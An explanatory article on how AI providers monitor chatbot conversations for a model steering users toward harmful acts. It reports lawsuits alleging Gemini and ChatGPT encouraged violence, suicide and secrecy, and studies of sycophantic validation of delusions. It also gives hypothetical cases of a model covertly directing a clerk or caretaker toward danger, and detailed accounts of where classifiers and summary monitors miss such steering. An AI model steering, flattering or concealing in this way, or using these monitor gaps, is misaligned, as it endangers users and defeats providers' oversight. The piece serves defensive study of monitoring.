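# Provider-side monitoring of conversations for a model steering a user toward harmful acts

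## What does it mean for a provider to watch for a model steering its user?

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude usually runs on a company's computers, and people reach it through a website or an app. The company that runs a model as a service and can see its traffic is the *provider*. Providers scan this traffic for abuse. According to The New Republic, OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 at more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, which is too much for people to read, so software does most of the scanning. One common tool is a *guard model*, a separate classifier that scores how unsafe a conversation is. A high score can produce a *flag*, an automatic mark that sends the conversation or the account to further checks.

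Most of this monitoring exists to catch people who want to do harm, but a model can also influence its user. *Steering* means that a model's messages move a user toward an act the user would not otherwise have taken, whether or not the model has a goal of its own. Much steering is harmless or even welcome, as when a chatbot persuades someone to see a doctor. The worry is about steering toward harmful acts. For example, a family's lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini pushed a Florida man to attempt an attack near Miami International Airport. Google says the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play.

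### Who can see a conversation

In the simplest arrangement, only the user and the provider see a chat, and the provider also developed the model. The provider holds much more than the chat's text. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) covers prompts, uploaded files, audio, data from connected services, the user's name and date of birth, payment details, IP address and times of access. It also covers saved memories, which are details that ChatGPT carries over from one chat to the next. When watching for steering, the more important half of the record is what the model wrote. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) separately states that Google collects the text, code and images that Gemini generates, along with summaries of chats.

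A provider can store a conversation without its staff reading it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells consumers that its employees cannot open users' chats by default. It makes exceptions for chats that users agree to share as feedback and for reviews to enforce its usage policy, where only designated safety staff have access.

Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a companion app or a bank's help desk. That company, the app operator, passes its users' messages to the model through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. It usually also writes standing instructions for the model that the user never sees. Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes between Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and the end users.

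The developer often sees less in this setup. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, which may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of its classifiers. Some approved customers can have the content left out of these logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company keeps no prompts or responses after it has processed a request.

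A cloud host can also come between the developer and the user. Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, which makes Microsoft the provider and OpenAI the developer. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, in a version from late 2024, describes how the service and Microsoft's staff analyse prompts and responses for harmful content. If a model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it, the developer may see none of the conversations.

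A provider could also watch the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps that many recent models write out before they answer. When OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, it hid these steps from users and app operators. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's explanation, which said that it might one day monitor the reasoning "for signs of manipulating the user", provided the steps are legible and reflect how the model actually reached its answer. With OpenAI's open-weight models, whoever runs the model gets the raw reasoning, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises against showing it to end users.

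The user and the provider each have only part of the evidence. The user knows what happened after the chat ended but not what instructions or reasoning lay behind the replies. The provider may have the instructions and the reasoning, and it can compare thousands of conversations with the same model, which no single user can do. But it usually can't see what the user did afterward.

### Three routes to the same act

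Suppose someone switches off a warehouse's burglar alarm one night after talking to a chatbot. At least three different conversations could have led to this.

In *misuse*, a person uses a model to help with harm they already intend. For example, a man who plans to rob a warehouse tells a chatbot that he manages the building and has forgotten how to turn off the alarm, and the chatbot explains how to do it.

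A model can also steer a user through mutual reinforcement, where each strengthens the other's false beliefs. Suppose a woman who used to work at the warehouse suspects that its alarm system records her phone calls, and the chatbot agrees. She brings more evidence, it agrees more firmly, and after three weeks it gives her a plan for getting into the building and disconnecting the alarm.

A model may also pursue an aim through a person who doesn't know about that aim. For example, an office assistant built on a model might have an aim that requires the alarm to be off at nine on Thursday. It tells a clerk that the alarm system is due for a routine test and walks her through turning it off. In a *covert instruction* like this one, a model directs a person to do something, and the real purpose is hidden from that person, from others, or from both.

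Each transcript ends with a chatbot listing the steps for switching off an alarm. The robber deceives the chatbot, while the chatbot deceives the clerk, but their final messages might look nearly identical, with a polite person, a plausible reason and a short list of instructions. Earlier messages may help. Someone who read all the messages in the woman's case would likely notice the three weeks of escalation, but a monitor that scored one message at a time could easily miss it.

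The remedies differ far more than the transcripts do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks, which it sorts partly by who has the bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Against a hostile user, the paper proposes training the model to refuse, watching for attempts to reach dangerous capabilities, and restricting who gets access. None of this would help the clerk, who has every right to use the assistant. Against a misaligned model, the paper proposes better oversight during training and, if that fails, treating the running model as an untrusted insider by monitoring its actions and limiting its access.

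The case of the woman with the suspicions is harder to classify under their scheme. If the chatbot agreed with her because training had given it a habit of agreeing, that might be only a mistake, but it could also count as misalignment, because Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned, instinctive bias. They also warn that the categories overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

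Mutual reinforcement is also the case with the most evidence from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude using an automated, privacy-preserving method. They found that the assistant sometimes endorsed elaborate persecution stories with words like "CONFIRMED" and wrote complete scripts for personal messages, including how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent the messages and later regretted it. In a separate set of chats on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received more approval than average. A provider that relied on user complaints would therefore miss much of this harm.

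### Suspect, victim, instrument

Abuse monitoring treats the user as the suspect. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) promises action when the company detects "that someone is attempting to use our tools" to plan or carry out violence. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity breaks the rules or suggests that the user may commit a violent act. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the usual consequences, all of which apply to a user or a piece of content: restricting the account, warning the user, blocking the sharing of content, and hiding a customised chatbot from others.

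When a model steers its user toward a harmful act, the harm starts with the model rather than the user, who may be a victim, an instrument, or both. The clerk is an instrument when she switches off the alarm, and she becomes a victim when her employer fires her for it. The woman who breaks in is a victim of the model's steering and quite possibly also guilty of a crime. Banning the clerk would be an odd response, and it would leave the same model talking to everyone else.

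This affects what a monitor has to look for. A person planning violence may reveal it by making a threat or naming a target in their messages. The clerk has no such plan, so any evidence is in the model's messages, its reasoning, or similarities between her chat and other people's.

The New Republic argues that the industry's safety frameworks "are simply not built to catch" a chatbot that initiates radicalisation. That seems about right as a description of what the published frameworks emphasise, but providers do sometimes examine their models' side of a chat. Google has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini conversations and assess whether the responses were inaccurate or harmful, in order to improve later models. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to de-escalate when a user is in distress. The study by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used the company's data to examine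 its own model. But Google's review and Anthropic's study serve mainly to improve or understand models. It remains unclear whether anything comparable runs on live traffic and can interrupt a conversation before the user acts.

### Must the model mean it?

It would be very hard for a provider to show that a model intended to steer someone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers a definition of intent that avoids any claim about minds. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. A stricter version, drawn from work inspired by criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from the result. To check the last two conditions, an investigator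 would need to know what the system in effect expects and values, and language models do not store either in a readily accessible form.

Harmful influence can also arise without anyone planning it. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A model trained on human writing picks up the manipulative habits in it, and a model trained to win approval or clicks may learn manipulative behavior because it is rewarded.

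*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as turning them for or against a public policy, while a control group read slanted information cards. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics like guilt and fear. They gave the other version only the goal and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions moved people more than the cards did on three of four measures, with no significant difference between the two. In the health experiment, however, only the version told to manipulate beat the cards at reversing people's preferences. The stakes were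 petitions and small bonuses, so the study doesn't show that a model could talk someone into a crime. It does suggest that a monitor looking only for a manipulative tone or for instructions to manipulate would miss influence that works without either.

European law takes a similar position. Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, which explains the Act's ban on manipulative AI, covers systems with the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The company need not have intended that harm, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even without intent to manipulate. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) compares this with negligence, where the test is whether someone could have foreseen the harm.

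Without intent, the definition of steering depends on what the user would have done otherwise, which a transcript rarely settles. The woman might have broken into the warehouse anyway. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem. They could seldom observe people's values or later actions, so they mainly measured the *potential* for harm in a conversation. A monitor can likewise pick out conversations in which a model is directing someone toward a dangerous act, and leave investigators to work out why. The reason matters because a bad habit copied from training data needs a different fix from an aim that the model pursues by any available means.

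### How to score a monitor

Three figures describe how well a monitor does its job.

*Recall* is the share of conversations containing harmful steering that the monitor flags. If 100 conversations contain harmful steering and the monitor flags 80, its recall is 80%.

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that a monitor flags. If it flags 100 out of 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate is 1%.

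The *base rate* is the fraction of all conversations that contain harmful steering. If 10 conversations in a million do, the base rate is 1 in 100,000.

The monitor affects the other two rates but not the base rate, and all three depend on what counts as harmful. A monitor might flag 95 of every 100 requests for help with a burglary but only 5 of every 100 conversations like the clerk's. If the provider published only the 95% figure, it would accurately report how often the monitor catches that kind of misuse, but readers would learn nothing about how often it catches steering.

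## Have chatbots already directed people toward harmful acts?

To measure what share of steering a monitor catches, a provider needs known examples to test it on. Some exist, although most are allegations in lawsuits. In one, a chatbot allegedly sent an armed man to a storage center near an airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. But no public case shows a deployed model covertly directing a person to serve a goal of its own.

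### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas was a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, who worked at his father's debt relief business. In the summer of 2025 he was going through a divorce and faced a charge of domestic violence battery, to which he pleaded not guilty. That August he began using Gemini for shopping advice, travel planning and writing help. Most public information about the next seven weeks comes from his father's lawsuit, which quotes the chats selectively.

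The fullest press account, the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, dates the change to mid-August. On August 12 Gavalas tried Gemini Live, a voice mode that responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told it that it was "way too real". The next day Gemini gained a memory of past conversations. On August 15 he upgraded to a $250-a-month subscription, which gave him Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most advanced model. According to the suit, the chatbot took on a persona he had not asked for and wrote to him as if they were a couple in love.

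That month he asked whether they were role-playing. Gemini answered no and called the question a "classic dissociation response", according to the complaint, as reported in *'Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real'* (Chow, 2026). In September it allegedly told him that his father was a foreign asset and that federal agents were watching his house. When he sent a photo of an SUV's license plate, Gemini replied as though it had looked up the plate and found that the agents had followed him home. It also allegedly pushed him to buy guns illegally and offered to find him an arms broker.

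On September 29 Gavalas drove about 90 minutes to a storage center in Doral, near Miami International Airport, with knives and tactical gear. Gemini had allegedly told him that a truck would arrive with a humanoid robot that would become its body, and that he should stage a "catastrophic accident" that left no evidence or witnesses. The companies and places it named were real, but no truck came. On October 1 Gemini sent him back for a medical mannequin that it said was in Room 313, but he could not get in. The suit alleges that the next day Gemini encouraged him to kill himself so that the two could be together, and continued after he wrote that he was terrified. He died that day. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes his father describing these events as a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide."

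Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on March 4, 2026. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offered its sympathies and said its models generally do well in such conversations but are not perfect. It also said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A spokesperson described the conversations to reporters as a long fantasy role-play.

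In May Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argues that the family's complaints about Gemini's design are really complaints about its output. It also argues that product liability law deals with tangible products, and that applying it to ideas would raise difficult questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. No ruling or other step in the case has been reported since.

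If the judge agrees with Google, the case could end without anyone establishing what Gemini wrote or why. There is some precedent for this. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, describes a mother who sued the maker of Dungeons & Dragons over her son's suicide. The courts dismissed her case because the alleged harm came from the game's storylines, not the physical product. FIRE also cites a tracker listing nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, so a ruling for Google could keep many transcripts out of public view.

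Other suits allege steering toward violence less directly. Fortune (2026) describes one brought by the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his death. OpenAI replied that it was not liable because he had misused the chatbot. The Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada raises the separate question of what a provider should do once it has flagged a dangerous user.

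### Did Google's systems notice?

Press accounts of the Gavalas complaint seem to contradict each other about detection. Chow and the Miami Herald both report an allegation that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times and that Google never restricted it. The flags came within five weeks, according to the Herald, and were labeled "sensitive query", according to Chow. But CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* quotes the complaint as saying that "no self-harm detection was triggered" and that "no human ever intervened". According to the same passage, Google's controls for escalating such a case were not activated either.

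Both allegations come from the same complaint, and they are compatible if a "sensitive query" flag is only a label. Google's software might mark messages on certain subjects and do nothing more, while "self-harm detection" would mean a mechanism that responds, for instance by stopping the chat or alerting a reviewer. The start of the quoted passage, given in a second Fortune article (2026), supports this reading. It concerns the time "when Jonathan needed protection", which may mean his last days rather than the whole five weeks. The family's claim would then be that Google's software flagged messages and nobody acted on the flags.

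Google's public statement does not mention the flags. Its point about the crisis hotline suggests that something detected his distress, but this could have been Gemini itself, since a model can offer a hotline number without an outside system intervening. The complaint's claim that "no human ever intervened" leaves open the possibility that a reviewer read the chats and did nothing.

According to Chow, Gavalas's own messages about self-harm and violence set off the 38 flags. Gemini's messages were better evidence of steering, since they allegedly included a real address and an instruction to leave no witnesses. It is not known whether any system at Google scored them, so if the family's account is right, Google may have had dozens of warnings without a single one about what its model was telling Gavalas to do.

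### Nineteen people's chat logs

The Gavalas complaint does not include full transcripts, and a family's lawyers naturally pick the worst passages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses whole logs, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose relatives reported it. OpenAI's GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats.

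Some of the logs came from people who answered a survey run from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers advertised it on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth, asking for volunteers for research on how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, could not be parsed, or showed no evidence of delusions. For some of the remaining cases, journalists had already confirmed the real-life events described in the logs.

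The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing violent thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fit the message on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but the researchers required a 9 for codes about self-harm and violence.

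The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on 560 messages and found 77.9% agreement. For the most sensitive codes, they checked every match by hand. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages the model had marked as suicidal or self-harming, but only 82 of the 133 it had marked as violent. Nearly four in ten of the labels for violent thoughts were therefore false alarms, even at the stricter threshold.

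When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It did worse with violence, which it discouraged in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence. The introduction and a chart say the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, while the text of the results says it encouraged or facilitated violence in 17%. The lower number may be a mix-up with the 16.7%, or the two figures may count slightly different things. Even if the lower figure is correct, these chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence about as often as they discouraged it.

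In one log, a man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back. It told him that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do so with her beside him.

In that exchange the man raised the idea of killing, and the statistics likewise cover chatbot replies to users who had already voiced violent thoughts. They are good evidence that chatbots sometimes fail to discourage violence and sometimes encourage it, but they show much less about whether a chatbot proposes violence to someone who hadn't considered it, which is what the Gavalas family alleges.

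The study's percentages do not apply to ordinary users, because the participants came forward believing a chatbot had harmed them and the researchers kept only logs with signs of delusion. With only 82 violent messages, one or two prolific users could account for much of the result. The study also has no comparison group, so it is hard to establish causes. For instance, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both write them and talk for longer.

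### Scripted conversations about extremism

Researchers can avoid self-selection by writing the user's messages themselves. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) did this with ten chatbots, some general-purpose and some sold as companions, and collected about 1,800 responses. The study was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The prompts covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject, they simulated a user first encountering extremist ideas, then growing more committed to beliefs they already held, and finally moving toward harmful action. The researchers rated each response for risk from one to five and recorded whether it challenged, redirected, sustained or intensified the harmful framing.

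Among mainstream chatbots, the average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. About one response in 30 was high-risk. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones because they more often validated users uncritically or emotionally. Claude was the only model that consistently de-escalated.

The scores changed little as the prompts moved from early curiosity to planned action, but they rose over the course of a conversation. The length of a conversation may therefore weaken a chatbot's safeguards more than how extreme the subject is. That would fit the Gavalas case. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Chow interviewed, suspects that Google's August 2025 decision to make Gemini's memory automatic and persistent may have contributed, because guardrails seem to weaken as conversations grow longer.

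Most high-risk responses came from Arya, a chatbot from Gab, which gave high-risk answers 162 times out of 180. Dukić and colleagues conclude that a system's design affects risk more than the user's prompts do. Provider-side monitoring assumes that the provider objects to what its model is doing, but a company that has chosen its model's slant has no reason to set up its monitor to flag the results as a fault.

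The study used scripts instead of real users, so it can't show that anyone was radicalised. It also provides little evidence that mainstream chatbots order people to do things. The riskier answers more often reinforced harmful narratives than incited violence, and the most common harm was validating conspiracy theories. Direct instructions like those in the Gavalas complaint look unusual by comparison, though a few scripted prompts don't closely resemble seven weeks of daily conversation.

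### Why would a chatbot write such things?

If the quotes in the Gavalas complaint are accurate, there are several possible explanations for why Gemini wrote them, and more than one could be true.

Google attributes Gemini's behavior to role-play. A language model continues the text it has, so a long spy romance tends to produce more spy romance. The family partly agrees, since their complaint accuses Google of designing Gemini to "never break character". The two sides disagree more about who is responsible than about the mechanism.

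Gemini's alleged denial that this was role-play is weaker evidence against Google's account than it appears, because a chatbot playing a character in a thriller would also deny it. But the exchange does suggest that Gavalas was no longer sure he was role-playing. The full log would show whether he had ever asked for a story and whether Gemini dropped the persona when he questioned it. It would also show what followed each reminder that Gemini was an AI, which matters because a hotline number offers little protection if the next message returns to the mission.

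Another candidate is sycophancy, where a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Google also seems to see sycophancy as a problem. It has since trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

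An investigator could test this explanation by checking who first mentioned each element of the plot. If Gavalas brought up the robot body, the agents and the warehouse, and Gemini only elaborated, agreement-seeking explains a great deal. His family alleges that Gemini introduced at least the persona and the missions. A model that simply agrees with the user should also back off when the user hesitates. Gemini allegedly kept encouraging Gavalas after he said he was terrified of dying, which fits staying in character better than it fits simple agreement.

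A third possibility is that the user was ill. The family's lawyer says that Gavalas had no history of mental illness, and The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit after Gemini allegedly convinced a man* likewise reports no documented history. He could still have had an undiagnosed condition, and he was under severe strain. His chats from before mid-August might show whether the false beliefs came before the romance with Gemini, but settling the matter would require medical records and accounts from people who knew him. Illness could explain why he believed Gemini and acted on its messages, but not why those messages included a real address and an instruction to leave no witnesses.

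Finally, Gemini might have had an aim. Taken at face value, its messages describe one, which was to obtain a body. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system has intent if it plans around the effects of its behaviour. Anat Lior, a law professor who spoke to the Miami Herald, rejects the idea that chatbots have aims, saying that AI is "not an entity with a self purpose or agenda," but a system could plan in this way without being the kind of entity Lior has in mind.

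The details of the case are better evidence, and they count against Gemini having had a real goal. If a model had one, its instructions should be able to achieve it. Gemini allegedly sent Gavalas to intercept a truck that never came, then encouraged his death, although he was the only person carrying out its instructions. The alleged events fit the plot of a tragic romance but make very little sense as a plan to get Gemini a physical body.

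A harder case would need evidence from outside the transcript. The provider could rerun the conversation many times with the same model, starting just before the first harmful instruction and changing one thing each time. If the user says he would rather not do it, a sycophantic model should drop the idea, and a role-playing one might write the refusal into the story. A model with an aim would more likely try another way to get the same result. The provider could also search for other users whom the model has nudged toward that result under different pretexts, and read any reasoning the model wrote before its replies. Only the provider can do most of this, because outsiders have only excerpts and can rarely rerun the exact version of the model with the same memories and hidden instructions.

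Software may struggle to draw these distinctions at scale. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to get their annotating model to separate role-play from what users sincerely meant, and they list errors that remained.

### From these cases to a model with a hidden aim

If the family's account is right, the Gavalas case shows that a chatbot's text alone can send a person on a dangerous errand. Gemini allegedly got an armed man to drive to a real building twice in three days, though it had no body, no accomplices and, as far as anyone has shown, no real access to license plate records. A model that did have a hidden aim might therefore find people willing to carry out its instructions.

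The Gavalas case differs in many other ways from that of the clerk with the warehouse alarm. Gavalas acted after seven weeks of romance and paranoia, which left many traces that a monitor could have caught. To act, the clerk would need only a plausible reason from a tool she trusted. Her conversation might be a few messages long and never mention weapons or death. A monitor that failed to stop the Gavalas conversations would be less likely to catch the clerk's, but stopping them would be little evidence that it could catch hers.

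The way these cases become public also skews the evidence. Families sue after a death, often with access to the chat logs, and the participants in the log study knew or suspected that a chatbot had harmed them. Someone who carried out a covert instruction and never learned its purpose would have nothing to report. The lack of a public case of this kind is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened, though it is not evidence that one has. Role-play, agreement-seeking and illness seem enough to explain the known cases.

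Some features of covert direction already appear in the allegations. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas to cut off contact with his father and to leave no evidence at the storage center. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* describes another suit against Google, in which the parents of a 13-year-old girl allege that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her self-harm from her family. The girl did not attempt suicide. Google responded that it has long shown hotline information in search and has built the same protections into its AI search features.

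In both cases, the chatbot allegedly helped keep other people from finding out. But the girl knew what she was hiding, and Gavalas had been given a purpose, although a fictional one. A chatbot can pick up secrecy from spy stories, or from a frightened teenager who doesn't want her parents to know. An investigator who finds a model telling a user to keep quiet has good reason to look further, but can't conclude from this alone that the model has a hidden goal of its own.

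## How does a provider's monitoring work, from message to reviewer?

Providers pick out conversations for investigation in stages. Software scans messages as they pass, slower software rereads some of them, other programs look for patterns across an account, and people review what remains. OpenAI described most of its stages in an April 2026 statement about violence. Anthropic and Google have described theirs across several documents.

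These stages could catch steering only if they analyzed the model's messages as well as the user's, their categories covered things a model might do wrong, and the stored record showed who had suggested what.

### Four days in an apartment building

Suppose the caretaker of a small apartment building for elderly people uses a chatbot at work. On Monday he complains that dust from building work keeps setting off the fire alarm. The chatbot explains how to put the alarm panel into test mode until the work ends on Friday. On Tuesday he needs to store paint and thinner while a roofer repairs the shed, and the chatbot suggests the boiler room, which is dry and has a lock. On Wednesday he mentions that strangers have been coming in through the back door. The chatbot recommends securing it with a chain and padlock at night, and adds that he needn't bother the building manager with such small jobs.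 On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks how to keep the residents warm on a freezing night. The chatbot, which has a memory of earlier chats, tells him to run the boiler at its highest setting until morning.

By Thursday night, the residents are asleep above a hot boiler and several cans of paint thinner, with no working alarm and a chain on the back door. The caretaker asked ordinary questions and meant no harm, and each of the chatbot's replies looks careless at worst. The chatbot may have been aiming for this outcome, or it may have given four pieces of poor advice. The provider would want to know in either case, preferably before the residents are in danger.

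### Checks during the chat

Some of the fastest checks recognise only material that someone has identified before. Hash-matching, for instance, compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known child abuse images. It cannot detect harmful advice that a model has newly written.

Classifiers can handle new material. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers build a traditional classifier from thousands of examples, each labeled safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from the differences between the two groups. A company therefore can't train a classifier this way until it has thought of a type of harm and found plenty of examples.

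Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models with special instructions or extra training, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Several can run at once during a chat, each checking for one type of policy violation. For apps built on Gemini, Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans for violations such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google Cloud, which rents Gemini and other models to businesses, offers filters for the same four categories, but they are off unless the customer turns them on.

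These checks cover the model's side of the chat too. Google Cloud's filters can block Gemini's outputs, and Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, from both users and Claude. But a check on the model's output can still be aimed at misuse by the user. For example, a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon stops the model from helping someone who asked for them. Google's examples of the behaviour it looks for in its consumer products are all things that a user might do, such as trying to generate content for illegal activities or using the results in a scam.

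None of the chatbot's messages to the caretaker contains a threat, an insult or a mention of a weapon. The closest category is "dangerous content". A classifier might flag Tuesday's reply under it if it could connect paint thinner with boilers, but more likely all four replies would pass.

When a real-time check finds something, the provider can intervene in the chat. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's hidden prompt and, in a few cases, stop Claude from replying. As of October 2025, OpenAI had a router that passed sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to a model better suited to them.

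If the model were causing the harm, the extra instructions would go to that same model. They might correct a careless habit, but they would protect less well against a model with its own aim. Passing the chat to another model would do more to disrupt the harm, although the new model might have the same fault or continue the plan it found in the transcript. The caretaker would get neither remedy, because he is not in distress and has broken no rule.

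### Slower checks by reasoning models

OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner, a model that takes a written policy and the content as input and determines how the policy applies. OpenAI can change the policy without retraining the model. Safety Reasoner is slower and more expensive to run than a traditional classifier. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

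OpenAI saves time and money by sending only some content to Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out content about those topics. Safety Reasoner then reviews that content and sorts the model's outputs into detailed categories, which help determine how the system should respond.

This arrangement limits how many harmful conversations the slower check can catch. Suppose the fast classifiers pick out 90 of every 100 harmful conversations about self-harm, and Safety Reasoner correctly judges 90% of those. Together they catch 81. Suppose the fast classifiers pick out only 5 of every 100 conversations like the caretaker's. Even a perfect second check would catch no more than 5, because the other 95 would never reach it.

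Some slower checks run after the user has the reply, which OpenAI does in some cases so that users don't have to wait. For its highest-risk subjects, Anthropic combines real-time classifiers that block content with more powerful offline classifiers that search for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). OpenAI also uses offline detection against people who try to use its models for cyberattacks. A check that runs an hour late could still protect the caretaker's residents, because their danger builds up over four days, but it would be too late for the clerk with the warehouse alarm, who acts within minutes.

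A reasoning model could also check for steering, given a written policy. The policy might cover any chat in which the monitored model proposes disabling a safety device or discourages the user from telling a supervisor. The open-weight version of OpenAI's tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, can already classify user messages, model replies or whole chats under any policy a developer supplies. So a provider wouldn't need thousands of examples to get started, but it might need them to do the job well. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and no comparable collection of steering cases is publicly known.

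### Patterns across an account

Some harms are visible only across many exchanges. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks.

Anthropic introduced a two-step method to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer. First, a model condenses each prompt and reply, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records the user's intent, any real-world outcome and details such as the language used. A model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates the potential harm and cites particular exchanges. If a reviewer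 agrees that the pattern looks worrying, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of others.

Anthropic's staff compared the short summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether there was harm. The model also has instructions to flag obvious harm that its list doesn't cover. It did so when users tried to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

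This method would give the caretaker's residents their best chance so far. A model given one short report mentioning the alarm, the thinner, the chain and the boiler could well detect the fire risk, even though nobody is likely to have written a category for paint thinner in a boiler room.

A summary might also lead a reviewer to blame the wrong party. A summary of Tuesday's exchange could record that the caretaker wanted to store thinner in the boiler room, or that he wanted storage space and the chatbot suggested the boiler room. Both are reasonable summaries, but only the second shows whose idea it was. A report based on the first could make the caretaker look like an arsonist. Sumers and colleagues say the summaries capture the user's intent, but don't mention whether they record who proposed each step.

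Grouping the summaries by user also works better for finding a bad user than a bad model. A model with a harmful habit might give one piece of dangerous advice to each of a thousand people, and no single account would look unusual. Another Anthropic system, Clio, groups conversations from many users by topic. In principle, a similar system could group Claude's suggestions instead and show, for example, that a new version had started telling people to switch off alarms.

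The caretaker's chat might not get these layered summaries, because advice about building maintenance fits none of the uses Anthropic described in 2025. Anthropic was using the summaries to monitor computer use and possible cyberattacks, and planned to extend them to chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Monitoring an account over time also requires knowing which messages belong to the same person. Anthropic lets app operators decide whether to pass on a scrambled ID for each user. If the caretaker's chatbot were part of a property-management app that sent no IDs, Anthropic would receive his questions mixed in with everyone else's. Google staff may review a Gemini API *project*, roughly one developer's app, if it consistently shows suspicious activity. In a large app, a few odd exchanges with one caretaker would be hard to notice.

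### Notes carried from one chat to the next

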